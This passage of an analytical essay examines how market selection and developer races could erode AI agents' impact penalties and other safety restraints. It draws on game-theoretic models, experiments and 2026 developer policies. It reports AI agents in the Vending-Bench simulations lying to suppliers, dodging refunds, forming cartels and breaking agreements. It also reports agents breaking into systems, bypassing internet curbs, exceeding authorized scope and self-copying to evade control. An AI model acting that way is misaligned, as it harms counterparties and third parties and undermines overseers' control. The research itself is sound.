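Both markets were harsh enough to bankrupt an average agent in its fifth round. In the first, an agent with 37 percent accuracy loses about 215 units a round and needs 80 percent accuracy to break even. In the second, an agent that uses 309 tokens per answer loses about 209 units a round and needs answers of no more than 100 tokens to break even.

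Accuracy rose in the control as well. With only ten runs, that could be chance, but the model may also tend to write longer and more careful instructions when asked to rewrite a prompt. Some of the improvement in the market with fines may therefore not come from selection, although its final accuracy was still significantly above the control's. The collapse in the token market is the firmer result because it ran against that tendency. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The prompts in the last rounds included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

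Pilgrim and colleagues present this as a demonstration, and the conditions favoured it. They calibrated the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot, and each market priced only one thing. The agents did not trade with each other or set prices. The market also had no customers, who would abandon a real arithmetic service that was wrong nine times in ten. None of the agents had an impact penalty, and accuracy is different from caution, so only the mechanism carries over to impact-penalized agents, not the numbers.

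### When caution goes with something that has a price

Accuracy fell in the token market because language models get more sums right when they write out their working, so agents that write less are usually less accurate. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. Biologists call such pairs correlated traits, and selection on one changes the other, whether or not anyone values it.

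Competition could remove caution in the same way. Suppose a booking agent uses 300 tokens per job, 60 of them to check whether its plan would cause problems for anyone besides its user. An agent that skips the check uses 240. If deployers consider only cost, and copy agents in proportion to the jobs each completes per dollar, then r is 300/240 = 1.25, and agents without the check go from 1 percent of the market to half of it in about 21 periods. No deployer has formed a view about how agents should treat third parties, and most won't know that the check existed.

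The token market is an unrealistic model of arithmetic, because customers of an arithmetic service would soon notice wrong answers. But it is a fairly good model of harm to third parties, because the people who would notice the missing check are then outsiders rather than paying customers.

Whether cautious agents cost more to run depends on how engineers make them cautious. A market that charged for SafeLife agents by the step would have selected against the crude penalty of 2019, which slowed them down, but in favour of AUP on the building task, where AUP sped them up. A penalty applied only during training need not add tokens once the agent is deployed. An agent may also be cheap because it does less of everything, including damage.

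Developers can't easily foresee which traits go together. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave much more broadly, and El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which training models to win over audiences also made them more harmful. Those links appeared in training, but a market that selects for one trait could also make the other more common.

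Selection could make an impact penalty ineffective even if every agent has one. The agent in the earlier example chooses between a bold action worth 10 points and an ordinary one worth 7. With an accurate impact measure and a penalty weight of λ = 1, it takes the ordinary action and earns its owner 7. If another developer's measure misses most of the bold action's effects and scores both actions' impact at 2, the bold action totals 8 and the ordinary one 5, so that developer's agent acts boldly and earns its owner 10. Customers who compare 10 with 7 will buy the second agent. Both developers can truthfully report a penalty weight of 1, so a survey of settings would not detect the loss of restraint.

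### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for people, a much worse outcome than the loss of a safety check. He reasons that competition will weaken safety measures and leave natural selection as a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

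He illustrates this with a story he calls hypothetical and speculative. Companies give their agents goals along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies weaken that to "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the weaker constraint generally does better because it has the extra option of breaking the law when that helps, even if it seldom does. Companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones, and people stop checking an agent's work after months without needing to correct it. A careful developer can't change the outcome alone, because others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete its own. Many generations of AI could pass in minutes, so all this could happen far faster than evolution in animals.

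The point about options applies most directly to impact penalties, but it holds strictly only for perfect optimizers. The AUP agents in SafeLife sometimes did better with a penalty than without one. And having more options helps an agent spread only if the people who choose agents reward the results. An agent that breaks the law and gets caught may cost its owner more than it earned.

Selection among language models does not always favour the selfish ones either. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a giving game over ten generations. The better-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral control, so a tendency in how each model writes strategies could explain part of the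 change.

### Breeding or wild evolution?

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. Dog breeding and life on the savannah both satisfy Lewontin's three conditions, but only life on the savannah reliably produces selfish animals. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Because people also decide which AI systems to build, release and retire, Boudry and Friederich describe AI as domesticated and expect its traits to depend on what the people in charge want. They do accept that AI systems would be a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

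This is a persuasive answer to Hendrycks, but it offers restrained agents much less protection. An agent without an impact penalty need not be selfish. It can obey its owner perfectly and be careless of everyone else, and a breeder who wants boxes moved quickly would choose such an agent. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". Breeders have selected some fighting dogs for viciousness towards animals, or towards people other than their guardian, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

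Charles Darwin also described an intermediate case, which he called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without planning to, simply by favouring certain animals or plants. Customers who pick the quicker robot select in the same way. Breeding can also produce traits that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The people who ate those potatoes presumably noticed the harm, but a comparable defect could persist much longer in an agent that harms only people other than its customers.

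Their evidence that competition can favour safety comes mainly from aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer over decades. They say competition favours safety only under pressure from consumers, regulation or liability law. Airline passengers demand safety because their own lives are at risk. The neighbour with the vase isn't the agent's buyer, so aviation is weak evidence about whether buyers would pay to protect her.

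The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published the main case against this reassurance in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. Boudry and Friederich draw almost the same distinction, but the two sides disagree about how safe breeding is and how close ecosystem scenarios are.

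One objection is that selecting for one trait can also change others. Breeding cows to give more milk didn't make them harder to keep in a field. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that this makes the systems better able to deceive people and escape control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a journal commentary, replied that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces, so it has fewer ways to cause problems than an agent with a bank account.

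Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubted that anyone is in charge of the breeding. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can modify and copy the model, and users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. A developer may select for docility while a downstream platform selects for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry answered that selection by many people still counts as breeding, since thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan. He argued that people's different tastes should produce a variety of agents instead of one selfish type. He compared agents that people breed for bad purposes to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

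Boudry has the stronger argument in this exchange about whether agents become selfish, but his own example is evidence against him on whether they stay restrained. People with ordinary commercial motives controlled the design of cigarettes throughout, and cigarettes still did great harm. Varied tastes would keep some restrained agents on sale, but only as many as buyers want.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) wrote in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry granted that this carries some risk, but pointed out that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. The gap in testing is serious for impact penalties because many of the side effects that a general penalty should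 prevent are ones nobody thought to test for. If two agents behave identically in tests, a deployer has good reason to choose the cheaper one.

An ecosystem without human buyers would be the worst case for restrained agents. When an agent copies itself onto other people's computers, it changes the world and greatly increases what it can do. AUP penalizes such gains, so agents without the penalty would make more copies. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which language models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, though they say this is not yet a result of evolution. They also expect imperfect attempts at control to favour whichever agents evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that agents reproducing in the wild would be very hard to eliminate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software,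 in which neither side wins permanently.

Neither camp has said how a regulator would recognize the point where breeding ends. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds and suggest assessing the whole system around a model, including how it copies and varies itself. The loss of restraint in an ordinary market would be easier to track. If firms disclosed how many restrained and unconstrained agents they start and retire each month, anyone could estimate r.

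## Why might developers who prefer restraint give it up?

Selection removes restrained agents once their makers start losing customers. A developer who expects this loss can cut the penalty weight λ before any customers leave. This is strategic erosion, in which developers give up restraint because of what they expect their rivals to do. If two firms drop their penalties in the same month, both may keep their market shares, so there would be no shrinking careful firms for an economist to find. Both firms may still wish that neither had dropped its penalty.

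### Two firms and a table

Suppose firms A and B each decide whether to run their agents with an impact penalty. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrained | B unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A unconstrained** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B keeps its impact penalty, developer A earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its penalty, A earns 0 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. A does better without the penalty either way, and so does B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting B doesn't change A's incentive, because if A thinks B will keep its penalty with probability p, A expects 3p from keeping its own and 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from dropping it, which is higher by 1 whatever p is.

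If a lone unconstrained firm earns only 2, perhaps because some customers leave or a court makes it pay for damage, A prefers to stay restrained as long as B does, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual carelessness is also stable, because a firm that stays restrained alone still gets 0 instead of 1. This is an assurance game, in which A's choice depends on how confident it is that B will stay restrained. If A gives that a probability of p, it expects 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from dropping it, so it stays restrained only if p is above one half. If staying restrained alone left A with −4 instead of 0, p would have to be above five sixths.

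Both calculations assume that A's choice has no influence on B's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption in the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose B stays restrained with probability q if A does, and with a lower probability q′ if A doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, A then expects 3q from restraint and 1 + 3q′ from dropping it, so restraint is better for A when q − q′ is more than one third. A's confidence in B gave it no reason to stay restrained in that game, but A's influence over B can, provided B sees what A does and has time to respond.

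### When ordinary incentives already favour safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't all race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make companies in older industries pay for more of their failures.

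They argue that market pressure works when buyers can find out how safe a product is, prefer the safer one, and will deal with the same company again. It protects outsiders less well. They give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' occupants. Liability and regulation exist partly to cover such cases.

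Askell and colleagues expected the safety incentives from buyers, courts and regulators to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't inspect a complex model for risks, and its developer may not understand them either. Some harms are so diffuse that a court could hardly hold one company responsible, and others are larger than any company could pay for. Companies can move to another country to escape regulation, and AI could advance faster than the courts can respond. All of these problems also weaken the incentive to use impact penalties, most strongly when an agent's effects are diffuse.

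Arriving first may be less of an advantage than people who make race arguments often assume. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies suggest that this advantage often outweighs the benefit of being first. If coming second is only a small disadvantage, a slower and more careful developer has less reason to panic.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" also lists five conditions that help companies cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the payoff analysis. High trust raises p, the probability that the other firm cooperates. A large shared gain raises the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), and low exposure raises the payoff for cooperating alone (0). A small advantage from cheating lowers the payoff for cheating a cooperative rival (4), and a large shared loss lowers the payoff when both firms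 cheat (1). Raising trust alone doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, so something else must reduce the temptation to cheat before efforts to build trust between developers can work.

### Adding risk to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

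Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance at:

s = μ / (e × n), or full safety if this is above 1

With μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), two teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80 percent chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

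Surprisingly, risk can rise as teams learn more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A leading team that learns its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI settles the race and that the winner loses everything if there is a disaster. Teams in their model take care only because of the second assumption. If the harm fell entirely on outsiders, teams would lose nothing by cutting safety, and all of them would choose to take no precautions (s = 0). Developers likewise have no self-interested reason to keep an impact penalty that protects strangers unless customers, courts or regulators intervene.

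*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. Safe developers pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at speed s, but with probability p_r a setback wipes out everything they earned. Developers tend to copy whoever earned more rather than reason about their rivals, so the model covers imitation, which lies somewhere between selection and strategic erosion.

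When the prize is close, it outweighs all other payoffs. If the whole prize, won at safe speed, is worth 1, two safe developers get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets s(1 − p_r), where s is its speed relative to the safe developer and p_r is the probability that unsafe development ends in disaster. The safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get s(1 − p_r)/2 each. With s = 1.5, developers as a group do better if all are safe once p_r exceeds 0.33, but imitation favours safety only when p_r exceeds 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone.

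Both two-firm games fall in the dilemma zone. At p_r = 0.6, a lone unsafe developer gets 0.6 against a safe one's 0.5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At p_r = 0.7, it gets only 0.45, so safety is stable once everyone has adopted it, but a developer would need to be about 82 percent confident that its rival will choose safety before doing so itself. When the prize is far off, what developers earn along the way matters more, and safe developers and those who copy their rival's last move can beat unsafe ones. In some long races, the group would gain from more risk-taking than imitation produces.

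The "group" in that model consists of the developers, and harm to anyone else doesn't count. The zone in which unsafe development is best for everyone is therefore best only for the developers. The setback also falls on the developer who took the risk, so p_r could be close to zero for an agent that breaks a neighbour's vase. Under the model, that carelessness would then count as beneficial innovation.

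Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a large enough disaster can make profit-seeking firms hold back without an agreement. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while knowledge of how to make it safe improves at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint isn't. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is.

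As a simplified case, suppose both firms' profits grow 10 percent a year if they race, and safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. Slowing to match safety knowledge lowers their growth by 5 percentage points, so both are better off slowing down if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year. They may still race above that point, because racing can remain an equilibrium.

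*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about a race to artificial general intelligence. There, players race however large the catastrophe is, because they would lose too much by coming second. The size of a disaster can stop affecting a firm's decision when the firm expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway, because waiting would not prevent it.

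Estimates of real risk can't settle which model applies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts gave competitive dynamics, on average, a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practice continues. But that harm could be a loss of more than $100 billion to other people, and a firm in these models holds back only for harm to its own profits. The same experts judged AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governance bodies the most responsible.

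### An experiment with 338 people

These models assume that players respond to payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) put people in a similar race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. Every round, each company chose either Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps.

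A Safe choice earned 1 unit of experimental currency if the rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. An Unsafe choice earned 2.4 if the rival chose Safe and 2 if the rival also chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

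These rules imply the following average earnings for players who never change their choice in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 60 percent risk, a player choosing between these two fixed plans should play Safe if it is at least 68 percent confident that its rival will too. At 90 percent risk, 3 percent confidence is enough. Yet participants in the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often (Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference, was −0.03). Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Unsafe less at the higher risk and that their general appetite for risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

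The findings about rivalry come from unplanned analyses. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just done so. Falling behind was more weakly linked to choosing Unsafe. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of falling behind was in the opposite direction. The data therefore don't fully support the claim in the paper's title.

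The evidence that players responded to the rival's move is stronger but still uncertain. In the pre-registered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the link shrank to about a one-third increase in the odds (p = 0.057). Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would cut corners without one. The players also bore all the risk themselves. Developers might take more care than online volunteers playing for small sums, or less if the harm reached only strangers.

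### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

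Anthropic's revised policy is the clearest case of strategic erosion among the large developers. Anthropic was not losing its place in the market, so selection can't explain the change, and its new condition for pausing refers directly to rivals. The policy resembles the pacing strategy of Fudenberg and Koh, in which a firm that is behind always races and the leader stops to let safety or its rival catch up. The two differ when firms are level. Pacing then requires both firms to pause while they are still near the safety threshold, but Anthropic's rule does not require a firm to pause when it has no lead. If every developer adopted that rule, none would have to stop in a close race.

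Some AI developers have reserved the right to change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would disclose the change publicly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says the company's adoption of the measures it describes may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. These clauses show that both companies expected rivals' conduct to affect their own, but not that either company has invoked its clause.

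But developers also held back in 2026 without waiting for others to do the same. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves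 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

No firm would pause in a strict prisoner's dilemma, so the pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument. They are weaker evidence that restraint will last. Each followed a failure or a worrying test at the company that paused, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, angry customers or another break-in. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market while it held back the successor, so the delay did it less harm. A firm can accept a few weeks' delay to fix a dangerous product and still refuse a permanent handicap that mostly protects other people.

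None of these decisions concerned an impact penalty. Pausing training slows a developer down, while a penalty limits what a finished agent does in every task. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because an agent that exceeds its authority is likely to cause side effects, but that overreach would have been a problem for OpenAI as well as for everyone else.

Developers' public statements are weaker evidence of their commitment to restraint than they appear. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, report that in January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." In September Amodei called for the industry to pace its development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, and more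 than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back the tools this would need. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

A chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing as one in an assurance game, because in both games every firm prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. The games differ in whether a firm would keep its word once the others had kept theirs. A small test of this is under way. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Such influence over a rival can make restraint worthwhile, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than shipping a slower agent.

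### "We will if others do"

The main proposed remedy turns such statements into conditional commitments, promises that bind a firm only if its rivals make them too. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues added these to their race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Before a race, two developers can agree to develop safely. If either refuses, nobody can punish either one for taking risks. If both agree and one cheats, either the partner or an outside institution slows the cheater down.

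In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, an agreement that binds only if both firms sign, and that punishes cheating, removes both obstacles to restraint. If A offers to sign and B refuses, A runs unconstrained agents and gets 1, the same as if it had never offered, so it no longer risks getting 0. If both sign, a sanction of 2 cuts the reward for cheating from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping the promise. If an inspector catches cheating with probability d, the cheater expects 4 − 2d, so d must exceed one half for the sanction to deter cheating.

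Han and colleagues' results follow this logic. In the dilemma zone, developers who keep their promises and punish cheats become common when punishing barely slows them down. When it slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and cheat anyway. Commitments also did better than punishing all unsafe development, which discouraged risks that were worth taking by the model's measure, though that measure ignores effects on anyone other than the developers. The paper's model covers pairs of developers, while a real agreement would have to cover several companies and any that enter the market later.

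An agreement also depends on what firms can see. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop permanently but don't know whether their rival ever would. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while at intermediate trust the firms may stop at once or never. Detecting a rival's stop faster usually helps, but at intermediate trust it can first make matters worse because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy about unreleased models makes pacing harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

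Openness helps when firms can respond to each other's actions. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals' progress can be dangerous. In their analysis, however, each team chooses a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, so learning that a rival is close only adds pressure to cut safety. A register of who has the strongest AI model could therefore do harm unless it also showed who was keeping to the agreement on restraint.

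Impact penalties are especially hard to verify, because an inspector can infer little about how a firm's agents behave from the λ it reports. The inspector would have to run both firms' agents on the same tasks, compare what they disturb, and repeat the comparison after each update. Checking whether a large training run has stopped is probably easier, so success with pauses wouldn't mean the same approach works for penalties.

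Conditional commitments also help only when firms themselves prefer mutual restraint. Suppose two firms' agents damage only strangers' property, and no court or customer makes the firms pay for it. Each firm might then earn 1 if both show restraint and 3 if both are careless. Neither would offer to sign a commitment to restraint, even if an inspector could easily check compliance, and the property's owners would have no say in the decision.

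## Do ruthless agents earn more than restrained ones?

A firm that drops its impact penalty for fear of its rivals is assuming that careless agents earn more. Several research groups have tested a similar assumption by putting language models into simulated markets and recording what they earned and how they behaved. None of the models had an impact penalty or any other limit on side effects, so even the better-behaved ones were not restrained agents in the sense used so far. They were better behaved in that they did less of what the studies measured, which was lying, price-fixing and producing harmful content. The evidence is therefore indirect, but it does show whether better-behaved models earned less.

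### A simulated year of running a vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives a language model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored on the money it has at the end. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the technology site TechFeed. Andon Labs instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In a multiplayer version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In at least one Arena test, agents were also threatened with shutdown if they underperformed, according to an online profile of the company, *Andon Labs*.

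In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the single-player test with about $8,017. Some of that money came from deception. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent price cut by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it had also ordered from competitors. It also avoided paying refunds, which saved hundreds of dollars over the year, a modest part of its profit of about $7,500. In the Arena it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reported, and it steered rivals towards expensive suppliers.

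The models that followed don't fit this pattern, which had looked like evidence that ruthless agents earn more. The table combines TechFeed's figures with those from two Andon Labs posts, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Conduct | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, led a cartel | About $8,017 alone |
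| Claude Opus 4.7 | Deceptive and power-seeking | Ahead of Opus 4.8 in both versions, behind GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted an offer to fix prices | Ahead of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models | Behind Opus 4.7 in both versions |
| Claude Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier, proposed cartels | Behind Opus 4.7 alone, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
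| Claude Opus 5 | Broke 11 agreements in the Arena | $11,182 alone, about $7,000 in the Arena |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke 2 agreements | About $7,400 in the Arena |
| Kimi K3 | Broke 1 agreement | About $3,200 in the Arena |

Fable 5's results count against the idea that deception wins. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but it finished behind both. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That difference is uncertain, because a gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

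Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs of the single-player test, where it had no rival agents to betray. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) wrongly gives that figure as its result in a contest where models broke their deals. In the Arena, Opus 5 broke more agreements than any other model and came second. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, so a good record on a developer's own tests didn't prevent it from breaking agreements.

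The winner, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, broke only two agreements, but at least one breach was well chosen. In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14. If three machines split the sales equally at $2.15, each makes 65 cents on a third of the drinks, or about 22 cents per drink sold at the location. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the machine at $2.14 makes 64 cents on nearly all of the drinks, and its profit almost triples until the others respond. Undercutting works best on rivals who still believe the promise, which may be why breaking eleven agreements earned no more than breaking two. The breach hurt the other two sellers but not the customers, who paid a cent less.

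### Was Opus 4.8 too honest or too gullible?

The drop in earnings from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is the best evidence in this series that good behaviour costs money. Both models come from the same developer. Andon Labs found some price-fixing in the newer model, but no sign of the deception and power-seeking it had seen in that model's predecessors. It subtitled its post "Better Alignment, Worse Performance".

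The poor score came mostly from mistakes that have little to do with alignment and that an honest agent could avoid. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership", more than Opus 4.6 had earned in a year. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales stopped, on the theory that it had a premium position. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

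Andon Labs was surprised by the result and reran the test with Opus 4.8's reasoning effort lowered from "Max" to "High". The model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it had used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it filled its working memory more often and had to compress its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made it forget things. If so, a good part of the loss came from the reasoning setting, which has nothing to do with honesty.

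Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 supports the idea that the model was easy to fool. It rates Opus 4.8 above Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment and nearly all measures of capability, but finds it somewhat less robust in several agentic settings, including prompt injection. In that attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A model that relies too readily on outside text would probably do badly with both prompt injection and a fraudulent wholesaler's email, though the two aren't quite the same.

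One item on the list, the higher prices Opus 4.8 paid suppliers, may actually result from honesty. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half what Opus 4.8 paid, and the earlier Opus 4.6 had gotten its 40 percent discount by lying. A model that won't invent rival quotes gives up a bargaining tool that worked in this simulation. Nobody has measured how much of the gap this explains. That would require comparing two copies of the same model, one of them instructed not to lie to suppliers.

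Opus 4.8 may also have behaved well for reasons that wouldn't last. When it turned down a cartel, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often recognized that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. They might behave better or worse in a real shop.

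### Training models on what sells

Vending-Bench tests finished models, but a developer under competitive pressure can also train a model on whatever customers respond to. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and then counted the falsehoods in the models' sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

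In the sales task, the model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches, working through its reasoning before each. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on the pitches and chose one. The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, discarded the losing pitch and trained the model to imitate the winning pitch and its reasoning. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments, so it could learn which parts of a pitch had worked. El and Zou trained on 1,024 products and tested on another 1,024.

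To score deception, they gave GPT-4o the original product description and the pitch, and asked whether the pitch misrepresented the product. They averaged three rounds of this check and had human evaluators assess its accuracy. For the other tasks, they used similar checks for disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

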